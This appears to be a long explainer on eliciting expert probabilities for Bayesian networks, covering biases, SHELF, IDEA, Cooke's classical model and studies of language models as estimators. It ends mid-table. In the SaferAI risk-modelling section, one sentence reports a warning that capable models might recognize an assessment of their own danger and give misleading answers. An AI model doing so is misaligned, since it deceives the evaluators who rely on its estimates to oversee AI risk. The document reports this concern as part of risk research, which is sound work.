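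The researchers then worked out how probable a swallowed object had to be to justify surgery. Three vets who had treated the ferret rated the possible outcomes from 0 to 100:

| | Swallowed object | No swallowed object |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 83.3 | 60 |
| No surgery | 23.3 | 100 |

Surgery gains 60 points if there is an object and loses 40 if there isn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of an object is 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. At 31%, the better choice was not to operate.

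Ranking the diagnoses would have been a poor guide to whether to operate. Suppose the program had given the swallowed object 45% and left gastroenteritis at 52%. Gastroenteritis would still be the top diagnosis, so a test that counts only top diagnoses would give the program the same score. But 45% is above the 40% threshold for surgery, so the vets should have operated.

The decision was also close. The ratings of one of the three vets implied that surgery was worthwhile once the probability of a swallowed object reached 32%, just above the program's answer. If the program had used only the ultrasound, as the original vets may have done in effect, its answer would have been 64%.

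Nobody knows which expert was right about the disease, because the owners declined a post-mortem examination. One ferret's case also can't show how often experts disagree this much. Even specialists see few similar cases in exotic animals, so experts on more common illnesses may well agree more closely. Still, the case shows how far apart the answers can be when the numbers come from different people, which random errors in a single network can't show.

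### Real biases and simulated ones

Overconfident noise in the Hepar II experiments made the smallest probabilities smaller, whereas doctors often overestimate small probabilities. In the survey that found inflated estimates of pneumonia, clinicians also estimated the chance that a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors had the disease. The limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios study* reports a median estimate of 5%, but the evidence supports 0.2 to 0.3%.

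In odds, that is about 21 times too high. A program that took its base rate from the clinicians wouldn't correct this. If a positive mammogram should raise her probability from 0.25% to 6%, the middle of the range that the evidence supports, it multiplies the odds by about 25. A program that starts from 5% and uses the correct figure for the mammogram will calculate 57%. The clinicians' median answer after a positive mammogram was 50%, so most of their error seems to have come from the base rate.

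Overestimates like these are common, though their size varies with the disease. *Estimating disease likelihood* (2004), an editorial on another survey, reports that only slightly more than half of the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the accepted figure for angina and stroke. Fewer than one in ten did for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Most who missed had guessed too high. The editorial adds that the accepted figure was itself an average from a range of observed frequencies, so small misses may not matter.

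Random noise poorly simulates a bias that pushes nearly every estimate in the same direction. Whether such a bias does harm depends on what the program has to compare. Suppose the correct posteriors for a patient are 6% for one disease, 3% for another and 91% for neither. If an expert makes both diseases' base rates 21 times too high relative to "neither", the program will calculate 45%, 22.5% and 32.5%. The first disease is still twice as probable as the second, so the error doesn't affect a specialist who already knows that the patient has one of the two. But a doctor who relies on the program to screen healthy people would wrongly conclude that this patient is probably ill.

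## What makes experts' probabilities more accurate?

Some biases disappear when a modeller changes what she asks for. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) counts base-rate neglect among these, since the modeller can ask for the base rate separately, as she would when building a Bayesian network. The conjunction fallacy is also easy to correct, since most people accept the logic once they see it. Anchoring, availability and overconfidence are much harder to correct, because they affect each separate number and often persist after being explained. Wishful thinking, such as a contractor underestimating the cost of a project he wants to win, is also hard to correct.

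### Before the questions

Experts need a precise definition of what they are estimating, since good judgement doesn't help them if they answer the wrong question. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran in 2014 for a study of future demand for British health services. Five experts had to judge how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035, and they had to agree on exactly what they were estimating before giving any numbers. Tredger, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Bias, guess and expert judgement in actuarial work*, advise insurers to take a simple-looking question apart and look for hidden assumptions. Wording the question as a count ("Of 100 pumps of this model...") also helps, because it names the group. The case for precise definitions is strong, though it rests more on common sense than on experiments.

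O'Hagan's experts also received a dossier of the evidence so that they wouldn't rely on whatever came to mind first (availability bias). This is a sensible precaution, but he reports no test of how well it works.

There is better evidence for training. In the forecasting tournament, an hour of training more than halved the overconfidence of people working alone. But practice on one task carries over poorly to others, so the practice questions should resemble the real ones. Sending out instructions may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried one method by email, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

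### Asking for a range

O'Hagan tested anchoring on about 180 people who took his courses. He asked them for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. People who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. The pattern held in all ten courses, except on one question in one course.

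He therefore prefers to let the expert supply the numbers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which he helped develop, the expert starts with the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. The facilitator, who runs the session, asks her to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside this range. If she could believe the report, the range is too narrow. She gives her median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, only after this check. She then gives her quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts.

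Starting with the extremes makes people consider the whole range, and O'Hagan expects the low and high anchors to roughly cancel when people choose the median. This is plausible, but he gives no experiment that tests the full sequence.

He has some evidence for asking about quartiles instead of a 95% range. In a small experiment, he asked people planning a taxi ride to Heathrow for a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and for one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes, so people didn't seem to distinguish the two levels of confidence. In 2007, Budescu and Du found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. Since the quartiles form a 50% range, asking for them may replace overconfidence with some underconfidence.

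The modeller can also name the values herself and ask for probabilities, as in "How likely is the pump to last more than 5,000 hours?" Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two studies in which this produced less overconfidence than asking for values to fit given probabilities. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* compares three remedies for too-narrow ranges under both ways of asking. Automatically stretching the ends of the range, combined with values fixed by the researchers, worked better. But any value the modeller names can act as an anchor. She could reduce this problem by taking the values from the expert's own extremes.

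In 10 studies by Hu and Simmons (2023), people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Asking them for a probability for every possible outcome usually made them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons had expected this to reduce overconfidence, since it makes people think about the alternatives. They think it instead reinforced what people already believed.

There is evidence that asking people why an answer might be wrong reduces anchoring. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Chapman and Johnson, who reduced the effect by asking people how the true value might differ from the anchor. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt are less hopeful about overconfidence. The remedies for it that Fischhoff reviewed had only limited success.

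A choice between two bets can reveal a badly placed median. If an expert's median for a pump's lifetime is 5,000 hours, she should be indifferent between winning $100 if the pump lasts longer and winning $100 if it fails sooner. Most experts strongly prefer one bet, and then move the median. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* reports that this procedure was quite effective.

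### Splitting a question into parts

The health study needed an estimate of the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. O'Hagan split this into the illness rate in 2012, the change in the rate by 2035 and the size of the population in 2035. Good data and official projections covered the rate in 2012 and the population, so the experts had to judge only the change. This kind of split works well when the parts are independent, meaning that learning the value of one wouldn't change anyone's view of the others.

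Splitting an outcome into smaller categories is riskier because it can raise the total probability people give it. O'Hagan asked people on a course to estimate probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw the category "less than 60" gave it an average of 7.7%. Those who saw it split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50" gave the two parts a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but the fault tree experiments with car failures had shown the same effect.

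### Several experts: SHELF and IDEA

In SHELF, experts first write down their judgements privately. The facilitator then shows everyone the results, and the experts discuss why they differ. After that, the group has to say what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if the experts still disagree with each other. O'Hagan says that his groups have always agreed on what this observer would believe.

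For the group's answer, he recommends asking a different type of question than the experts answered on their own. If they gave medians, the facilitator might name three values and ask for probabilities. If the question stays the same, the experts tend to haggle over a compromise between their medians.

Discussion lets experts share what they know, but it also lets a senior or forceful person dominate, and the wish to agree can make a group overconfident. In O'Hagan's workshop, the group put the chance that the illness rate would increase by more than 4% at 20%, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 25%. The experts had reasons for the lower figure, but O'Hagan admits the written record doesn't give them, so a reader can't tell whether the group had learned something or had persuaded itself without good reason.

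The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts less pressure on people to agree. Burgman (2026) lists its main steps. The experts agree on what the question means, make a first estimate, discuss their differences and then give a final estimate privately. The organizer combines the final estimates with a formula, such as a simple average. Each estimate has four parts: a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies in that range.

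Nobody knows which protocol gives the most accurate answers. O'Hagan explains that a fair test would need to assign many real experts to protocols at random and ask them many questions in their own field whose answers later became known. The forecasting tournament assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, but they were volunteers forecasting world events.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts instead of having them discuss their estimates. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn, and the model gives more weight to those who do well. For each question, an expert gives her median and a 90% range, leaving a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should on average have 0.5 true values below her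 ranges, 4.5 between the low end and the median, 4.5 between the median and the high end, and 0.5 above.

To score her, the organizer compares the share of true values in each of the four parts, s, with the expected share, p. With N questions, he calculates

T = 2N × (sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four parts)

where an empty part counts as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which he looks up in a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). These are the scores of three imaginary experts on ten questions:

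| Expert | Below range | Low end to median | Median to high end | Above range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For Anna, T is 20 × (0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)), or 1.5. The true value fell outside Anna's range on one of the ten questions, outside Ben's on four and outside Carl's on six.

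An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Anna's information score is 0.5, Ben's is 1 and Carl's is 2, their weights are about 77%, 23% and just under 1%. Carl's narrow ranges hardly help him, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Cooke's method also drops everyone below a minimum calibration score, which the organizer sets so that the combined forecast scores as well as possible.

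Scores based on few questions can reveal only large differences between experts, though the differences usually are large, according to Nane and Cooke (2024) in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used this scoring method between 2006 and early 2015.

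The organizer then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for each possible value. He shouldn't average the ends of their ranges. If one expert says 10 to 20 and another says 30 to 40, averaging the ends gives 20 to 30, where neither expects the truth to be. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that forecasts made by averaging the ends failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies.

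### Are the weights worth the trouble?

Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 older studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same questions and score that had set the weights. This gave performance weighting an advantage.

Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of a study's test questions, checked them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. On average, performance weights scored 1.44 times as high as equal weights on new questions, down from 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

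The score in this comparison is still calibration multiplied by information. On new questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, but scored higher overall because their information score was about twice as high. Someone who mainly fears overconfident forecasts could reasonably choose equal weights from the same results.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng did the same with 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If you leave out one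 toss that landed tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the toss you left out gets only a 32% chance of tails. Cooke is right about this bias, but he developed both the method and the score he uses to test it.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, looked at single best guesses instead. Taking the median of the experts' combined distributions, rather than averaging their medians, improved predictions by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights. Equal weights need no test questions, so a modeller can get most of the benefit without them. This helps because Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the full method as fairly demanding.

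Related test questions can also make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. If all ten questions ask about oil demand in different countries, an unexpected recession that lowers demand everywhere could cause the expert to miss most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that Cooke's score is too harsh in such cases. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as an estimated 11 to 13 independent ones.

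A simple correction is to use this smaller number for N. If the ten questions in the example counted as only six, Carl's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03, and his weight from just under 1% to about 8%. Adding more related questions doesn't help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions counts as at most about 15 independent ones.

Experts often misjudge the same questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke measured where each true value fell within each expert's forecast. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. When all the experts make the same error, averaging or weighting their forecasts cannot remove it.

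### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If an expert has a track record, the modeller can correct her probabilities on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The number b corrects overconfidence. Suppose things an expert gives a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, and things she gives a 10% chance happen 25% of the time. Her odds of 9 to 1 should be 3 to 1, and her odds of 1 to 9 should be 1 to 3. Both corrections take the square root of her odds, so b is 0.5 and a is zero. Her 99% then becomes 91%, and her 60% becomes 55%.

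The number a corrects estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The clinicians who overestimated the base rate of breast cancer gave odds about 21 times too high. Setting a to minus the logarithm of 21 and b to 1 changes their 5% to 0.25%.

This formula can't produce a negative probability, unlike the one for removing random noise. But it leaves an estimate of zero unchanged and greatly changes other small probabilities. With b at 0.5, it raises an expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a fault to 3%. If the expert's record contains only everyday events, the modeller has no evidence that the correction is right for rare ones.

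An imaginary case from Nane and Cooke shows how much recalibration can sometimes achieve. Two forecasters each use ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and give each probability on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. It rains on 1% of the days when the second says less than 50%, and on 99% of the days when she says more. The second gets the better Brier score, and Nane and Cooke use this to argue against judging experts by such scores. But she is also more useful to anyone who has seen her record, because they can read her forecasts below 50% as 1% and those above 50% as 99%.

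Real experts' errors are less regular. A correction may transfer poorly from one task to another, as training does. One value of b also won't suit an expert who overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. The modeller should estimate a and b from some of the expert's past answers and test them on the rest.

### A range as an imaginary sample

As real cases arrive, the program can use them to correct the expert's probabilities. It needs a weight for her opinion relative to the new data, and her range can provide one.

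The cardiologists said that 30 to 40% of babies with an underdeveloped left heart would grunt. Spiegelhalter and colleagues assumed a chance of about 2 to 1 that the true share was in this range. That makes half the width of the range, 0.05, equal to one standard error, the typical error of a share that someone estimates from n cases:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / n) = 0.05

This gives n = 91, so the cardiologists' opinion counts as much as having seen 91 of these babies, 32 of whom grunted. The hospital then recorded 19 real cases, of which 7 grunted. Adding these to the 91 gives 39 in 110, or 35.5%. The estimate barely changed because it was already accurate.

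Now suppose the estimate had been poor, and 12 of the next 20 babies grunted. How far the program moves depends on the width of the range:

| Range the expert gives | Imaginary sample | After 12 in 20 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50% | 3.5 in 10 | 52% |
| 30 to 40% | 32 in 91 | 40% |
| 34 to 36% | 796 in 2,275 | 35% |

Halving the width of a range makes the imaginary sample four times as large, so the program is slow to correct an overconfident expert's errors. The width doesn't affect the diagnosis of the next baby, because the program uses only the current best estimate for that.

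At the extreme, a range of 0 to 0% implies an infinite sample. For each question, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used the smallest sample implied by any of the possible answers. For aortic stenosis, this was 69 cases, so the cardiologists' estimate of zero for cyanosis became 0 in 69. One of the four real babies had cyanosis, which raised the estimate to 1 in 73, or 1.4%. But if an expert gives 0 or 100% to every possible answer, every implied sample is infinite and the program can't learn at all. They suggested treating each zero as a range from 0 to 4%, which would make it about 1 case in 49.

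The arithmetic follows from Bayes' rule, but the sample size depends on what the expert meant by her range. Nobody had told the cardiologists how to interpret theirs, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues admit that the 2 to 1 assumption is somewhat arbitrary. A modeller can avoid this by asking for a range with a stated probability.

### Which numbers deserve the effort?

O'Hagan's workshop took a day and produced three distributions. At that pace, the cardiologists' 999 probabilities would have taken 333 days, so a modeller has to choose where to spend the experts' time.

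O'Hagan describes a procedure that the European Food Safety Authority recommends. Modellers first make a quick best guess and give a likely range for every number. They then run a simple sensitivity analysis, moving each number in turn to the ends of its range. They carry out a full elicitation for the numbers that change the answer most and use the quick guesses for the rest.

The quick ranges are the weak point. If the modellers are too sure of a number, they will give it too narrow a range, so it will seem unimportant and nobody will look at it again. It would be safer to widen all the ranges at this stage and check every zero separately.

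### Did elicitation rely on outdated psychology?

Kynn (2008), in *The 'heuristics and biases' bias in expert elicitation*, accused statisticians of treating Tversky and Kahneman's papers from the early 1970s as the definitive research on how people judge probabilities. She wrote that more recent work had largely refuted many of the papers' claims, and that researchers writing about elicitation had almost completely ignored over a decade of research on frequencies, as well as work on framing (how the wording of a question affects the answer).

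Large replications have confirmed anchoring and most of the results on representativeness, and people's ranges are too narrow even when researchers choose the questions at random, so "refuted" is too strong. The research on frequencies also matters less for a Bayesian network than Kynn implies, because the program does the calculation that people find easier with counts. Her point about framing is stronger. Estimates of the death rate from diabetes differed by a factor of 100 depending on the wording. Tredger and colleagues found that framing also affected actuaries' estimates of how closely risks are linked, although many of their samples were small.

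Later guidance only partly answers her. O'Hagan still starts from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article but accepts, as Gigerenzer argued, that some apparent overconfidence may come from researchers choosing surprising questions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt treat base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, the most fiercely disputed biases, as easy to correct. Neither makes wording questions as frequencies a main remedy. Burgman's 2026 list of biases includes framing as well as the familiar problems of small samples, anchoring, availability and overconfidence. Calleo's work from the same year improves how experts are scored but not the questions they answer.

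The bigger gap is in the evidence for the remedies. Experiments support training with feedback and asking about fixed values, and data from real expert panels support combining several experts' distributions. Precise definitions, evidence dossiers, starting with the extremes and the impartial observer are justified mostly by their plausibility. O'Hagan acknowledges that the protocols reflect what their developers judge, from evidence and experience, to work best.

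## Do language models repeat the biases when they supply the probabilities?

Careful elicitation is slow and experts are scarce, so some modellers now put the same questions to a language model. This is a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of human writing and is then trained further to give useful answers. In the disease example, the language model would supply the 1%, the 80% and the 10%, and a separate program would apply Bayes' rule to them. The separate program prevents mistakes in combining the numbers, but the numbers themselves can still be wrong, as they can when a human expert supplies them. A language model could easily have picked up some such errors from the human writing it learned from.

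### ANCHOR, step by step

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, describe a system that estimates which of two outcomes is more likely. Suppose the question is whether a parcel will arrive on time or late, and the user adds that it is snowing. The system works like this:

1. The language model writes sentences for and against each outcome, and then lists the factors they mention, such as bad roads or an experienced driver. It repeats this until the list is long enough.
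2. A clustering program groups similar factors. The language model names each group and removes duplicates.
3. The system finds the three groups closest in meaning to "it is snowing" and takes up to five factors from each. It asks the language model several times which of these factors the snow supports, keeps those with enough votes, and then asks it to remove any that aren't clearly relevant.
4. For each remaining factor, the language model estimates the probability that the parcel will be on time.
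5. Two Bayesian networks combine these estimates, and the system takes a weighted average of their answers. One network treats the factors as independent once you know the outcome. The other puts related factors under a hidden variable, such as "road conditions", so that they don't count as entirely separate evidence.

Step 4 produces P(outcome|factor), but the networks need P(factor|outcome), and ANCHOR uses the first number in place of the second. This causes no error in the simpler network if the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, as ANCHOR assumes, although it looks like confusion of the inverse. The posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is correct even if the separate likelihoods aren't.

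The simpler network gives wrong answers if the language model's estimates reflect a base rate other than 50%. Suppose parcels are on time only 20% of the time, and three independent factors each double the odds of that. The correct odds with all three are 1/4 × 8 = 2, or 67%. For each factor alone, a well-informed language model would estimate 33%, which is odds of 1 to 2. The simpler network would multiply these odds together and get 1 to 8, or 11%. This is lower than the 20% base rate, even though all three factors make on-time delivery more likely, because the network has counted the low base rate three times. INTERNIST-1 had the same problem with its evoking strengths.

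Qiu and colleagues tested whether ANCHOR agreed with people about which of two added facts supports an outcome more strongly. ANCHOR scored 60.6% with the language model Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 47.0% for asking the same model directly for probabilities and 33.3% for guessing. In a separate comparison, removing the network with hidden variables lowered the score from 59.6% to 50.6%, so allowing for related factors seems to help. But the test checks only the order of the probabilities, so ANCHOR could score well even if all its probabilities were too high.

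### Filling in published tables

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine and finance, kept the diagrams, and had eight language models fill in the probability tables. They measured how far the models' probabilities were from the published ones using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithms of the probabilities.

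GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all did better than giving every possibility the same probability. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a question at length before answering, did worse than their ordinary counterparts. For seven of the eight models, asking for each probability separately and scaling the answers to total 100% worked better than asking for a whole row of probabilities at once. Nafar and colleagues point out that when a model writes a whole row, the early numbers can influence the later ones.

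An estimate can be much better than equal shares and still cause a large error. If a disease affects 1% of people, an estimate of 5% is about 26 times closer by this measure than an estimate of 50%. But the specialist described earlier also used 5% instead of 1%, which raised the calculated probability of disease after a positive test from 7.5% to 30%.

Language models' estimates are more useful when combined with a few real cases. Nafar and colleagues treated each estimate as an imaginary sample of cases, much as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did with the cardiologists' ranges, but the modeller chooses the sample's size. GPT-4o's estimates combined with three real cases came closer to the published networks than 30 real cases alone did. With 10,000 real cases, the data did best without the model's estimates.

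These networks are public, so the language models may have seen the numbers in training. To avoid this problem, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, included private records from 78 people with dementia whose homes had sensors. The task was to predict urinary infections. The researchers asked language models, in 100 different wordings, how strongly each of ten measurements should count, and gave the answers to a simple prediction program as its prior. The program reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than it would have without this prior.

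Capstick and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo make predictions directly, on public data. These predictions implied different weights from the ones it gave when asked for them. After seeing examples, it updated its predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires on a diabetes data set but not on a heart disease data set. These results are a good reason to leave the inference to a separate program, although GPT-3.5-turbo is very old and newer language models may be more consistent.

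### Nurses who never operate

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared people with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers could then compare each reported posterior with the one implied by the same participant's prior and likelihoods.

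The 294 people, who came from an earlier study by other researchers, gave answers close to their implied posteriors, and so did the language models. But in at least 99% of trials the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which means that anyone who performs surgery must be a doctor and the posterior should be 100%. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it answered the questions about likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 95% when it answered them last. The order also affected people's answers, but less.

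The experiment can't show whether the language models use base rates properly, because with zeros like these every prior leads to the same posterior. But the zeros would matter in a Bayesian network, as the cardiologists' zeros did.

Vitali and Banaji also report what they call hypocrisy. In another scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and someone said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. People rated this statement slightly negatively and the language models rated it much more harshly, although both had used base rates about men and women in their own estimates. For the language models, this is less inconsistent than it seems, because if no nurse ever performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the statement is wrong.

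### Stated probabilities and decisions

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so their answers are poor evidence about the language models of late 2026. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning) and Llama-4 Scout, along with the older DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to either diagnose the same patient or decline to.

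In all 16 combinations of language model and disease, the model's diagnosis helped predict who was really ill even when its stated probability was already known. Using the diagnoses as well as the probabilities reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others. So a modeller who collects only the probabilities loses some useful information, though not much with the stronger models.

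Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. For example, if half of all patients exercise, and a disease affects 10% of those who do and 30% of those who don't, it must affect 20% overall. All the language models were typically much less coherent than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Doing well on the test of decisions didn't guarantee coherence. A Bayesian network would hide incoherent estimates, because it calculates the overall figure from the parts instead of using the model's own estimate.

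### Good averages, narrow ranges

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the calibration of language models on questions with known answers. They asked the models to predict how often various AI agents succeed at computer security tasks, given the results of other agents. Each model answered as five imaginary experts, and the researchers averaged the answers.

On the three sets of tasks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. Both models were also well calibrated. The open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well.

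The imaginary experts' ranges of plausible values were much worse, containing the truth only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the task. Nobody had specified how often the ranges should contain the truth, so it's hard to say exactly how overconfident the experts were. Still, the pattern resembles that of people, who are fairly well calibrated on some questions but give ranges that are far too narrow.

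### Where would a human-like error come from?

A language model that makes a human-like error may be repeating an answer it has seen, because the Linda and taxicab problems appear in many textbooks and web pages. Copying can also hide a bias, because the textbooks usually give the correct answer. Changing the numbers in a problem is a simple test for copying. If 60% of the cabs are Green and 40% are Blue, and the witness is still right 80% of the time, the correct answer to the taxicab problem is 73%. A language model that says 41% has probably copied the standard solution, and one that says 80% has neglected the base rate.

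The error may instead come from human judgement in general, since the training text is full of people's estimates and reflects what they like to write about. In that case, models should also make the error on new questions that nobody has published. They should overestimate what is written about often and underestimate what is written about rarely, just as people who read about murders overestimate deaths from homicide and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Researchers could test this by training two small language models on the same text, with many more articles about homicide added for one of them, and comparing their estimates.

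Later training is another possible cause. Developers reward answers that people prefer, and people may prefer confident ones. Yamin and colleagues warn that this stage could distort the probabilities a language model states. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions before and after that training. If the overconfidence appears only afterwards, the text the model first learned from is not the only cause.

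These studies can't separate the causes because they tested only finished language models. For example, Nafar and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and worst on those with more even probabilities, which suggests overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Nafar and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, but the two companies may also have used different text. The zeros for nurses could likewise come from articles that treat surgery as a doctor's job or from later training that favours definite answers.

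The right remedy depends on the cause. A correction on the log-odds scale could reduce overconfidence from later training, but it would not remove bias that comes from newspapers' choice of stories. Researchers also need to repeat each question many times, because random variation can produce human-like errors without any of these causes.

### Two sets of estimates for one attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, builds Bayesian networks to estimate how much AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. It began by asking cybersecurity experts to turn the results of AI tests into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

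*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares people and a language model on one of these networks, which describes a ransomware attack on a small company. Nine human experts estimated the network's numbers using the IDEA protocol, with a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts with different backgrounds, gave its estimates in a single round without discussion. Claude's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in the attack succeeds, were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The estimates of how much AI would increase the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

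Modest differences can multiply into a gap of that size. Suppose an attack has six steps, Claude's probability for each is 6% lower than the humans', and its estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as high. Claude's total is then 0.94⁶ × 0.5³, or about one twelfth, of the humans' total. A few very large estimates also raised the humans' average.

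SaferAI's researchers think the language model may have underestimated the risk. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about five language models, which gave lower risk ratings than senior and specialist security professionals. But nobody knows the true risk in SaferAI's scenario, so the humans could equally have overestimated it. Lorenz and Fritz also got different results when they repeated the ransomware study with other language models. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted that very capable AI would increase the numbers of attackers and attacks by more than the humans predicted, while GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the humans'.

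They also repeated SaferAI's first study, in which experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to succeed in developing malware:

| Estimates compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Two panels of human experts | 16.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 and the first human panel | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and the first human panel | 12.8 points |

Both language models' estimates were closer to the first panel's than the second panel's were. This makes the models plausible substitutes for another panel, but it is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the two panels differed so much.

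One apparent bias in the ransomware study came from a badly worded question. Both language models estimated that AI would make ransom payments smaller, which made no sense. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that the average payment among them is $550,000. Most of the imaginary experts had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz asked clearly for the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They found the problem by reading the language models' reasoning, and could fix it without holding another meeting.

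*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unsolved problem. It also warns that language models, unlike human experts, are estimating the danger from systems like themselves, and that more capable models might recognize such an assessment and give misleading answers.

### Does it help to ask a hundred copies?

It is easy to ask a language model the same question many times, but averaging its answers, as with people's, removes only random variation and leaves any error the answers share. In one version of the surgery experiment, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100%, so their average was the same as any single answer.

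If every pair of answers has errors with correlation r, then n answers are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones:

| Correlation between errors | 5 answers are worth | 100 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
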